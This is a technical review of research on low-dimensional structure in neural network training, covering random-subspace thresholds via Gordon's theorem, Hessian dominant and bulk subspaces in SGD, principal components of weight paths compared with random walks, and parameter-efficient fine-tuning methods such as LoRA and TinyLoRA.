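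d* ≈ D − w²

The theorem uses w², although the paper's abstract leaves out the square. Two flat subspaces of dimensions d and s generally meet once d + s reaches D, and here w² takes the place of s. The theorem also applies outside neural networks. In a tutorial on estimation, Vershynin uses it to recover an unknown signal exactly from measurements.

In 2026 Cheng and colleagues restated the condition in terms of a closely related quantity and limited how gradual the jump in success probability can be. For a convex region, success is at least 95% likely when d is 6√D above the threshold, and at most 5% likely when d is 6√D below it. With a million weights, that margin is 6,000 dimensions, or 0.6% of D. The jumps they simulated were much sharper. In a problem with 128 constrained directions, the probability rose from 10% to 90% within about 12 dimensions, whether D was 1,024 or 16,384.

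### A ball of solutions

Suppose the solutions fill a ball of radius r, with its centre at distance R from the starting point. A random subspace captures, on average, a share d/D of the squared length of any fixed vector, including the one from the starting point to the centre. The point of the subspace nearest the centre is therefore at a squared distance of about

R²(1 − d/D)

The subspace hits the ball if this squared distance is at most r², so d must be at least D(1 − r²/R²). With D = 1,000, the threshold is 190 when r/R = 0.9 and 750 when r/R = 0.5. Gordon's condition gives the same thresholds, because it subtracts the squared width of the ball's shadow from D. That squared width is about D × r²/R², or 810 in the first case and 250 in the second.

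A ball-shaped set of solutions can't account for the small dimensions measured in 2018. To get the digit classifier's threshold of 750 out of 199,210, the ball's radius r would have to be 99.8% of R, the distance from the starting point to its center, so training would start almost at the edge of the ball. Cheng and colleagues conclude that random subspaces are essentially ineffective for small, round targets.

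In the toy problem, by contrast, the solution set is flat, and the threshold is 10 whether training starts one unit away or a thousand. The set extends infinitely in 990 directions, so a subspace tilted only slightly towards it will eventually meet it. For small subspaces to work in a real network, the low-loss region must be much more like this set than like a ball, but it is still finite, so the threshold depends on the starting distance.

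### A bowl with steep and gentle directions

Near a minimum, the loss is often well approximated by a bowl whose shape is given by the Hessian. Each eigenvalue λ_i of the Hessian is the curvature in one direction. The settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid, which has the radius r_i = √(2ε/λ_i) in direction i, so it is narrow where the bowl is steep. Larsen and colleagues derived an approximate upper limit on the threshold from a starting point at distance R:

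d* ≲ sum over all D directions of R² / (R² + r_i²)

Each direction in which the ellipsoid is much narrower than R adds almost 1 to the sum, and each direction in which it is much wider adds almost 0, so the sum is a soft count of the steep directions.

For example, a bowl with 1,000 weights might have curvature 100 in 10 directions and 0.001 in the other 990. If the target is a loss of 0.05 above the minimum, the radii are about 0.03 in the steep directions and 10 in the gentle ones. From a distance of 1, the limit is about 20, half from the 10 steep directions and half from the 990 gentle ones together. From a distance of 10, the limit is 505, because each gentle direction now adds 0.5.

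This limit uses only the distance to the minimum, so it has to allow for the worst direction. Cheng and colleagues derived a formula that also uses Δ_i, the distance to the minimum along each direction i. Twice the excess loss that remains at the best point of the subspace is, on average, about

sum over all D directions of κ λ_i Δ_i² / (λ_i + κ)

where κ is the number for which the sum of λ_i / (λ_i + κ) equals d. A larger d gives a smaller κ and leaves less loss. In the example, with the start at distance 10, the formula gives a threshold of 505 if the minimum lies along one steep direction, the same as the limit. If the distance is spread evenly over all 1,000 directions, the threshold is 100. And if the minimum lies along a gentle direction, the starting point already meets the target.

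The formula is an approximation from random matrix theory. It predicts an average and doesn't guarantee success. Cheng and colleagues tested it on simulated bowls, keeping the bowl and the distance fixed while turning the starting point towards the steepest direction. This changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37. Over 30 such cases, the formula's median error was 0.45%.

The same geometry helps to explain pruning, the deletion of weights from a trained network. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied a procedure for finding a winning ticket, a small subnetwork that still trains to full accuracy. The procedure trains a network, deletes roughly the smallest 20% of its weights, resets the others to values from early in training, and repeats. Deleting weights confines the network to the subspace where those weights are zero, and a round succeeds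 if that subspace still meets the low-loss region around the trained network. Paul and colleagues used the theory of Larsen and colleagues to show that the Hessian's eigenvalues limit how many weights one round can delete, with flatter regions allowing more. The calculation matched experiments that deleted weights at random. Deleting the smallest weights did slightly better, because these tend to lie along flatter directions.

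### Better starting points and better directions

If the theory is right, starting closer to the low-loss region should lower the threshold. In the ball example with r/R = 0.5, reducing R by a quarter lowers the threshold from 750 to 556.

Larsen and colleagues tested this with burn-in subspaces. They trained all the weights normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps, then drew a random subspace through the resulting point. Sixteen steps cover only about 2,000 images. For high target accuracies, more burn-in generally lowered the threshold, although it gave no advantage to the three-layer convolutional network on MNIST. The final weights differ from the random starting weights by a combination of d random directions and the direction from the start to the burn-in point, so one direction taken from training can replace many random ones.

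Lottery subspaces take all their directions from training. The full network is trained once, and the principal components of the path its weights followed are computed. These are the directions in which the path varied most. The network is then reset to its original starting weights and trained again using only the first d of these directions. In networks with 20,000 to 272,000 weights, 20 to 60 dimensions were enough for full accuracy, depending on the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy jumped at about ten dimensions.

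"Full accuracy" here means the accuracy of an ordinary network after three to five passes through the data, which is a modest target. A lottery subspace saves no work, since ordinary training has to come first. Gordon's theorem doesn't apply to it because its directions are not random. Still, the experiment shows that some subspaces containing a solution have far fewer dimensions than a random subspace would need.

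The team also compared random subspaces of up to 4,096 dimensions with lottery tickets, which train only a subset of the individual weights. With the same number of trainable values, lottery tickets did no better than random subspaces, except for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. The tickets did badly when the team pruned a very large share of the weights, because this could remove a whole layer. But the team used only two passes of training to find the tickets. Paul and colleagues report that repeated pruning can remove about 90% of the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without any loss of accuracy, so the comparison probably understates how well lottery tickets can perform.

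### Whether training finds the solution

Only the first half of the condition is sure to hold for a real network. A random subspace will almost certainly miss a region of any shape if d + w² is too small, but the guarantee of a hit applies only to convex regions, and the sublevel sets of networks are generally not convex. For instance, a region made of two separate patches has the same width as the convex set that also fills the gap between them, and a subspace may pass through the gap. Cheng and colleagues get around this by applying the theorem to a convex piece of a single low-loss basin. A subspace that hits that piece contains a solution, and the rest of the region can only make a hit more likely.

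Computing the width for a real network is also impractical, so Larsen and colleagues measured the threshold and used the theory in reverse to infer the width. For the digit classifier of 2018, a threshold of 750 would mean that w² is about 198,460. This gives a small threshold a geometric interpretation but does not predict the threshold. A simplified network may help. When the team replaced a trained network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, the threshold on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was fairly close to the original.

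The theory also leaves out the optimiser, which can miss a solution that the subspace contains. For example, a larger lottery subspace contains every point of the smaller ones, so the best available accuracy can't fall as d grows, yet the measured accuracy fell in several runs. Cheng and colleagues compared AdamW, a variant of Adam, with gradient descent plus momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), using the same random seeds for both. A convolutional network with 19,466 weights needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions with gradient descent plus momentum as with AdamW.

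Curvature alone does not yet predict how many dimensions training will need. For the same convolutional network, Cheng and colleagues approximated the loss by a bowl around the trained weights and found a threshold of 431 dimensions, measured from the random starting point. Training in random subspaces needed 6,144 dimensions to succeed half the time. For a fully connected network with 6,634 weights, the order was reversed: the bowl gave 1,478 dimensions and training needed 939. The optimiser may not account for the whole gap, because the first test defines success by the loss remaining in the bowl and the second by the real training loss. The bowl may also be a poor description of the loss that far from the minimum.

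A low training loss also doesn't guarantee good performance on new data. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights reached its training target on CIFAR-10 in about 6,000 dimensions. Training the full network better made the target stricter, and none of the subspace sizes in that experiment reached it. In a separate, more carefully tuned experiment, a subspace of about a million dimensions, 9.4% of D, matched the full network's accuracy on held-out images.

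Gordon's theorem treats the weights as one list of D numbers, regardless of layer. Rotating the whole weight space would mix weights from every layer but leave the threshold unchanged, because a uniformly random subspace has no preferred axes. Cheng and colleagues proved a version in which each layer has its own random subspace. If each subspace is large enough for its layer, together they contain a solution with high probability. The proof assumes that each layer has a set of good settings and that any combination of them works, which is a strong assumption because layers operate on each other's outputs. By default, their method divides the d dimensions among the layers in proportion to size. In the network with 6,634 weights, separate subspaces for each layer needed 939 dimensions in total, the same as one subspace for the whole network.

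## Observations of gradients and weight paths in ordinary training

Ordinary training can move the weights in any direction, yet researchers often describe it as happening in a small subspace. This description merges three claims:

- A random subspace of moderate dimension contains a solution, as the random-subspace experiments showed for easy tasks.
- The path that the weights follow in ordinary training stays close to some small subspace.
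- At each step, the gradient lies almost entirely in the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply.

None of these implies the others. For example, the gradient can point along steep directions at every step while the weights make lasting progress in other directions, because the steps along the steep ones cancel out.

### The Hessian's two subspaces

The Hessian is a D × D matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction along which moving changes the gradient only in that same direction. Its eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. At a distance c from the minimum along an eigenvector, the slope is λc and the extra loss is ½λc². The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

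In the toy problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups, the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 200, one per group, and 990 eigenvalues of zero. Gradient descent moves only along the ten steep directions, so all three claims hold. The toy problem therefore cannot show how some of the claims can hold in a network while others fail.

For the digit classifier with 199,210 weights, the Hessian has nearly 40 billion entries, so researchers find its top eigenvectors with the Lanczos method, which only needs products of the Hessian with single vectors. In a classifier with k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace, and the D − k directions orthogonal to it make up the bulk subspace. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the number of prominent eigenvalues at a few tens for language models, which have no small set of classes.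 Both subspaces depend on the current weights, so they can rotate during training.

### Gradients in the dominant subspace

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. They trained image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch. For the measurement itself, they computed the gradient g and the Hessian over the whole training set. If g_top is the part of g in the dominant subspace, the fraction is

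f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

This fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so in the fully connected network nearly all of the gradient lay in ten directions out of 89,610.

For a wider range of cases they used a test that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. They estimated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random direction in the dominant subspace and nearly zero for one in the full space. In trained networks it was 0.86 to 0.99, including networks trained with Adam, on random labels, or on a regression task with no classes.

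The dominant subspace also changed slowly. After about 100 steps, it kept much of its overlap with the dominant subspace at later steps, whereas the span of the next ten eigenvectors soon changed. The overlap was steady for subspaces of up to nine dimensions and began to drop at ten, so the number of classes minus one may be a better estimate of the dominant subspace's dimension than the number of classes.

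From these two findings, Gur-Ari and colleagues tentatively concluded that learning may take place in a tiny, slowly changing subspace. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so if nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from g_top, a step against g_top alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. This argument assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the length of a step.

### Training with one part removed

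Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this directly. They trained with SGD until a running average of the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace passed 0.95. They then continued with either Dom-SGD, which keeps only the part of each update in the dominant subspace, or Bulk-SGD, which keeps only the part in the bulk. They recomputed the subspace at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain the results.

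The experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and a transformer (the kind of network used for language models) on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative. In all three, the training loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and rose slowly in the long run. Under Bulk-SGD it fell about as well as under ordinary SGD. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when the convolutional network had a training accuracy of about 53% and the transformer 69%.

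Song and colleagues' share is a ratio of lengths, whereas f_top is a ratio of squared lengths. At a share of 0.95, the bulk part still has 31% of the gradient's length and 10% of its squared length, so it is small but not negligible. Removing the larger part barely hurt training.

The datasets were small, because computing Hessian eigenvectors at every step takes a lot of computation. But *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different setting, where several machines train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. It finds that the gradient increasingly aligns with the dominant subspace, while the part of the update that sustains training lies mainly in the bulk.

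The alignment depended on noise. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, with a small learning rate, the dominant share of the gradient dropped almost immediately to nearly 0. When they switched the other way, it jumped to nearly 1. Yet the weights followed nearly the same path under both methods, so the direction of the gradient at a single step doesn't reliably indicate where the weights will move over many steps.

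### Steep oscillation and gentle progress

A loss with only two weights reproduces all of this:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

For a quadratic loss with curvature 1,000 along x and 1 along y, the gradient at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length is along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175. Steps along x can remove at most that 0.05, and the other 0.125 remains until y shrinks.

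To imitate random batches, Song and colleagues split the loss into two halves, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, whose average is L. Each SGD step follows the slope of one half, picked at random. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step gives

x_new = 0.9x ± 0.01y

y_new = 0.9999y ± 0.01x

In full-batch training the ± terms cancel, so x shrinks by a tenth at every step and soon vanishes, leaving a gradient that points along y. In SGD, each step also kicks x by 1% of y in a random direction. The kicks and the shrinking balance when x is typically about 2.3% of y. Because the curvature along x is 1,000, the slope along x is then about 23 times as large as the slope along y. The gradient therefore points almost entirely along x, but the steps along x only undo recent kicks. The only lasting progress is along y, which falls by 0.01% per step and would stay fixed under Dom-SGD.

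Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analysed such losses in terms of the step size. Take one direction with curvature λ, at a distance c from the minimum, and let the gradient noise along it have variance κ². After one step, the expected squared distance is

(1 − ηλ)²c² + η²κ²

This is smaller than c², so that the step lowers the expected loss, only if

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

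Noise lowers the learning-rate limit for a direction, especially when the weights are already close to the minimum along it. In the two-weight example, with x at its typical 2.3% of y, the limit for x is 0.0001. That equals the learning rate in use, so steps along x leave the expected loss unchanged. The limit for y is about 0.32. Any learning rate between these two limits lowers the expected loss along y and raises it along x.

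Deng and colleagues proved that an interval like this exists for quadratic losses with many directions, provided the steep curvatures are large enough compared with the gentle ones. They also showed that, with a constant learning rate and a distant starting point, the dominant share of the gradient first falls as the weights move down the steep directions, then settles at a high level determined by the noise and the curvatures. If the share is already very close to 1, it tends to fall whatever the step size.

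The proofs assume that the loss is exactly quadratic and that the dominant subspace contains a fixed share of all directions as the network grows. In a real classifier, the dominant subspace has about ten directions out of thousands or millions. The theory therefore explains the mechanism better than it predicts the alignment of any particular network.

Large learning rates cause alignment even without noise. In full-batch gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is above 2, this factor is below −1, and the weights jump from one wall of the valley to the other, farther out each time. The sharpness often climbs until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network this way with η = 0.1. The sharpness levelled off near 20, and the dominant share of the gradient rose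 sharply to nearly 1. Again, keeping only the dominant part of the updates stopped progress, and removing it did no harm.

Updates from momentum and Adam are less aligned with the dominant subspace than those of plain SGD. Song and colleagues measured this with an effective learning rate for each subspace, which is how far the weights move per unit of slope there. For the transformer, plain gradient descent had a rate of 0.01 in both subspaces. Adding momentum lowered the dominant rate to 0.007 and raised the bulk rate to 0.083. Adam with momentum had a dominant rate of 0.0004 and a bulk rate of 2.66. Across their experiments, a higher bulk rate went with faster training, which may partly explain why these optimisers work well.

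### Speed, stability and sharpness

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained from the first step with Bulk-SGD, which removes the dominant part of each update. At low learning rates it mostly did about as well as SGD, but at higher ones the loss often diverged. Under SGD the sharpness rose and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD it kept rising, along with the length of the gradient. The dominant part of the update thus seems to limit the sharpness, although it barely lowers the loss.

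Zakarin and Singh also scaled the dominant and bulk parts of the update separately. A larger bulk part gave a lower training loss, but the networks with the highest test accuracy had relatively large dominant parts, so a good training loss is not enough reason to remove the steep directions.

The dominant subspace does contribute very early in training. A network that switched to Dom-SGD at step 30 kept improving until about step 50, and Bulk-SGD was slower during this period. This fits the measurements by Gur-Ari and colleagues, in which the gradient moves into the dominant subspace only after some initial steps. The finding that Dom-SGD fails applies to training after that point.

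Zhou and colleagues used the split to speed up training, multiplying the dominant part of each update by α and the bulk part by γ. In a transformer with two million weights, changing α from 0.1 to 3 hardly affected training speed, but larger values caused more frequent spikes in the loss. Setting γ to 3 made training much faster, while tripling both parts made it diverge. With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, two image classifiers needed 50 passes through the data to match the test accuracy that ordinary training reached in 200.

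The Lanczos method is too slow for large models, so Zhou and colleagues also estimated the dominant directions from the principal components of recent updates. This works because the updates oscillate most in the steep directions. They did this separately for each block of parameters. On language models with 72 million and 134 million parameters, this version trained about twice as fast as AdamW.

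Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *DOME*, treat the steep directions as noise to filter out. Instead of using the Hessian, they look for the directions in which the gradients of single examples differ most from their batch average. Removing these directions eliminated most of the gradient's length without harming learning. It also made training more robust to heavy gradient compression, which engineers use to reduce communication between machines.

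*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives a correction term from the noise in the steep directions. Adding this term to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness develop more like that of SGD. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) predicts that the sharpness under SGD settles below 2/η by an amount proportional to the noise variance along the sharpest direction. This variance should scale as the batch size to the power −1 (the measured exponent was −1.21), so smaller batches lead to lower sharpness.

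The failure of Dom-SGD does not mean that training needs every direction in the bulk. In *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) ranked the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the gradient instead of by curvature. At each step they kept the smallest set that captured a chosen fraction of the gradient's squared length, and training kept going only when this fraction was very close to 1. On four standard equations, including the heat and wave equations, training in these directions matched full training when a line search set the step length by looking for one that lowered the loss enough.

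If the subspace can change at every step, one dimension is always enough to contain the gradient, because the gradient lies along a single line. To learn whether training as a whole stays in one small subspace, researchers have to look at the path of the weights.

### Subspaces built from the path

Li, Tan and colleagues (2021; not the team that measured intrinsic dimension in 2018) retrained a network inside a subspace built from the early part of an ordinary run. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, they trained a small ResNet with 78,330 weights on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights after each of 30 passes through the data. As with the lottery subspaces of Larsen and colleagues, they then retrained it from the same starting weights along the first 15 principal components of the saved path.

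The confined network reached an average accuracy of 85.2%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training. Using 7,982 frozen random directions had given this network only 58.4%. The confined network also soon passed the accuracy the first run had when the team stopped saving weights, so the subspace contained better weights than any the team had saved. In several standard networks, some with millions of weights, 40 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training.

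The theoretical explanation applies to extremely wide networks. Their weights barely move during training, and to a good approximation they move only along the gradients of the network's outputs at the starting point. If a few combinations of these gradients dominate, the weights stay near a small subspace. Li, Tan and colleagues call these conditions too ideal and rely on the experiments instead.

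This is the best evidence that ordinary training stays near a small subspace, because it tests whether the subspace is good enough to train in. The team also reported that the first five principal components accounted for over 90% of the variance of the saved path, but this is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Random walks look low-dimensional too

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis (PCA) finds in a path with no structure at all. In a random walk, each step goes in a fresh random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the walk uses a new dimension each time. Even so, for a long walk the k-th principal component holds a share of the variance equal to

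6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 76% for the first two and 89% for the first five. The first few components account for so much because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Positions close in time share most of their steps, so the path changes slowly and a few slow waves describe most of it. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth curve that looks like purposeful motion.

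The paper compared this prediction with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The principal components' shares of the variance broadly matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, as one would expect if the weights also drift steadily in one direction. For a random walk inside a bowl, the theory predicts that PCA picks out the directions with the least curvature, because the walk can move farthest along them. The main directions of a path may therefore lie in the bulk even when the gradient points along the most curved directions.

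A fair test needs a null model, a random path that matches the real one except in the directions of its steps. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression, builds one by shuffling the lengths of the real steps, giving each a random direction and adding them up. Part of the low dimension it measured at small scale was compatible with such a random walk.

Yongzhong Xu has studied the paths of transformers in a series of papers, three of which report how much of the path a few components capture:

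- Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks with about 290,000 weights on arithmetic modulo 97. Such networks can memorise their training examples first and only much later, quite suddenly, do well on new ones, which researchers call grokking.
- Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, used transformers that had attention layers but lacked the usual feed-forward layers.
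- Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories.

The table compares these results, and that of the small ResNet, with the values for a long random walk. The last model has to be compared with a different value, because Xu measured each position from the starting weights and did not subtract the average position. Measured this way, the first component of a random walk accounts for 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation.

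| Network | What was measured | Result | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 78,330 weights | Share of first five components | over 90% | 89% |
| Transformers that grok | Share of first component | 68–83% | 61% |
| Attention-only transformers | Components needed for 90% of variance | 3–4 | 6 |
| 51-million-parameter transformer | Share of first component, from the start | 78–81% | 81% |

Most of these paths are only slightly or moderately more concentrated than a random walk, and the largest model's path is not more concentrated. For the grokking networks, Xu compared the paths with a random walk and found the first component 5 to 20 standard deviations higher, so chance does not explain the excess. The attention-only result did not carry over to ordinary transformers. When Xu added feed-forward layers, the paths no longer collapsed onto three or four dimensions.

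In the 51-million-parameter model, the main direction of drift was stable over short stretches but turned by about 71° between the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000. Independent random steps would have given about 90°. Part of the turn may have occurred because Xu doubled the weight of a second task in the loss at step 4,000. A fixed subspace found early in this run would have missed much of the later movement.

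Single-batch gradients were no better aligned with this drift than random directions are, and the drift was nearly at right angles to the directions of greatest curvature. The path and the gradients therefore indicated different subspaces in the same run. With SGD instead of AdamW, the path stayed close to a straight line, even at the same validation loss.

### Few path directions, full-rank matrices

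Variance is only an indirect guide to whether a subspace matters, so Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, also checked accuracy. The networks were transformers with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters that learned three arithmetic tasks at once. Xu took the total change in the weights during training, kept only the part along the first few path directions, and tested the rebuilt network. Two to six directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy on every task (two to four in the largest model), but reaching 99% sometimes took more than 30. The rebuilt networks kept the final values of the input embeddings and output layers, so the test covers only the layers in between.

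Rebuilding a network is easier than training one in the same directions. The straight line from the starting weights to the final ones is a single direction that would rebuild the network perfectly. The first components of the path tend to lie close to that line, so the method is bound to have some success. The 2021 retraining experiment is a harder test, because the optimiser had to find a good point inside the subspace.

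The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. A low-rank matrix is the product of two thin matrices and takes few numbers to store. In these networks, the change in each weight matrix did not have low rank, which is surprising if the whole path needs only a few directions. Capturing 90% of the squared size of a matrix's change took about half of the full rank, and capturing 99% took nearly four fifths.

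The two findings are compatible because a path direction is a list of changes to all the weights at once, and the part of the list for one matrix can have any rank. For example, if training only adds a multiple of the identity matrix to a 128 × 128 weight matrix, the path is a straight line, but the change has full rank, 128. Conversely, a rank-one change is the product of a column and a row, and the path can pass through many dimensions as these vectors vary during training.

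Xu also compressed the final weights without using the path. Reducing the change in every matrix to rank 64 gave between 3% and 87% accuracy, depending on the network and its settings, whereas five path directions gave 93% to 99%. Stacking the changes to all the matrices and compressing them together to half of the full rank gave at most 11% accuracy.

Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, made the matrices harder to compress. In the largest model, the rank-64 version kept 74% accuracy with the weakest decay and 8% with the strongest. Yet the changes were spread over the ranks in nearly the same way in both cases, so a component's size was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it.

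## Fine-tuning language models with very few trainable parameters

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that was pretrained in a much longer run on general data and already has most of the skills required for the new task. The intrinsic dimension is then the number of directions needed to get from that starting point to a good enough solution. In theory, this number is lower when the starting point is close to the low-loss region, and for language models it can be very low.

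### Two hundred numbers for a paraphrase test

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the 2018 random projection method to pretrained language models, with θ₀ in the formula θ = θ₀ + P z holding the pretrained weights. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, a full matrix P with 1,000 columns would need 1.42 terabytes, so the team used the Fastfood transform instead. The d trainable numbers in z also had to adjust a new output layer, which started from random weights.

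In MRPC, the smaller of the two main tasks, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The task has about 3,700 training examples, and RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its ordinary accuracy on it with 207 trainable numbers, or 0.00006% of its weights. On QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, it needed 774. The 90% threshold is lenient, as it was in 2018. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% of the pairs right, a run confined to a subspace needs only 76.5% to reach the threshold, and random guessing would get about 50%.

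The figure of 207 comes from a variant called structure-aware intrinsic dimension, which gives each layer i its own trainable scale λ_i:

θ_i = θ₀,i + λ_i × (P z)_i

The scales count towards d, so a model with m layers has d − m numbers left for z. The scales let training enlarge the changes in layers where they help and shrink them elsewhere. The table shows the 90% intrinsic dimension with and without the scales.

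| Model | MRPC, no scales | MRPC, layer scales | QQP, no scales | QQP, layer scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The scales lowered the dimension in seven of the eight cases, so it helps to let layers change by different amounts.

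Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models generally needed fewer dimensions on MRPC across eight families of pretrained models, and other datasets gave the same trend. By contrast, the dimension stayed about level as networks grew in the 2018 MNIST experiments, and it rose in one of the materials experiments. Larger language models are usually more accurate, so easier targets can't explain the trend. But the models also differed in their pretraining, and training one family at many sizes would have cost too much. BERT-Large is an exception to the trend, since without layer scales it needed more dimensions on MRPC than BERT-Base.

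To see what pretraining contributes, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling, although the pretraining data did not include the tasks. Some early checkpoints have no value, in some cases because even ordinary fine-tuning could not beat always giving the most common answer. They interpret the d numbers as a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. The 207 numbers are therefore a poor measure of how much information it takes to recognise a paraphrase, because most of that information is in the 355 million weights.

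### LoRA

The most widely used method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took the work on intrinsic dimension as their inspiration and guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix has low rank. They froze the pretrained matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + B A

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is the chosen rank. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so training begins at the pretrained model. After training, BA can be added to W₀, so the model runs as fast as before.

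For an m × n weight matrix, LoRA at rank r trains two thin matrices with (m + n)r entries in total, compared with mn for the full matrix (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers for it, 2,048 times fewer. The saving shrinks as the rank increases, and at rank 2,048 LoRA trains as many numbers as the full matrix has.

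On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA with 4.7 million trainable parameters did about as well as full fine-tuning at translating questions into database queries (73.4% against 73.8%) and better at judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% against 89.5%). Rank 1 was nearly as good as rank 64 on both tasks when LoRA was applied to at least two of the four attention matrices in each layer.

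LoRA differs from a random subspace in three ways. First, it limits the rank of the change to each matrix separately, whereas a random subspace limits the number of directions for the whole network. The change along any one of those directions can have full rank. Second, LoRA learns its directions, because training adjusts both factors. Hu and colleagues found that two rank-64 runs with different random seeds learned several directions in common, while two random matrices of the same size shared none. Third, the changes LoRA can make to a matrix do not form a subspace, since the sum of two rank-1 matrices, for example, usually has rank 2.

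If A stays frozen at its random values and only B trains, the set of weights that training can reach is flat again. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this version on mathematics problems in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. It scored 43.0%, against 42.5% for ordinary LoRA, so training A brought no gain in that case.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

Even at rank 1, LoRA trains about three million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model, because every matrix needs its own pair of factors. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA. It builds the change to a matrix W as follows:

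1. Split W into rank-1 pieces by singular value decomposition. Each piece has an output direction, an input direction and a strength. Keep the r strongest pieces and freeze them. The output directions form a matrix U, the strengths Σ and the input directions V.
2. Draw u small random matrices P₁ to P_u, each r × r, and freeze them too.
3. Train only u numbers, v₁ to v_u, and set the new matrix to

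W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

4. Let several matrices share the same v.

The change to the weights is proportional to v, so TinyLoRA trains in a flat subspace of the form θ₀ + P z. Its directions come partly from the model's own weights, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues used random directions over the whole network. TinyLoRA's main experiments used r = 2 because higher values gave worse results.

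Sharing trainable numbers among matrices brings the count down to 13. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so training 196 numbers gives each matrix its own. With 13, about 15 matrices share each number. Morris and colleagues found that sharing among all matrices of similar depth worked better than sharing among nearby matrices of the same type. With 13 numbers, sharing by depth would mean one number for about every two layers.

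The team trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. On GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, training 13 parameters raised the instruction-tuned 7B model's score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. In a second experiment, the team trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average score in per cent.

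| Model | Before training | 13 or 16 numbers | One per matrix | Two per matrix | 100,000–130,000 numbers | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
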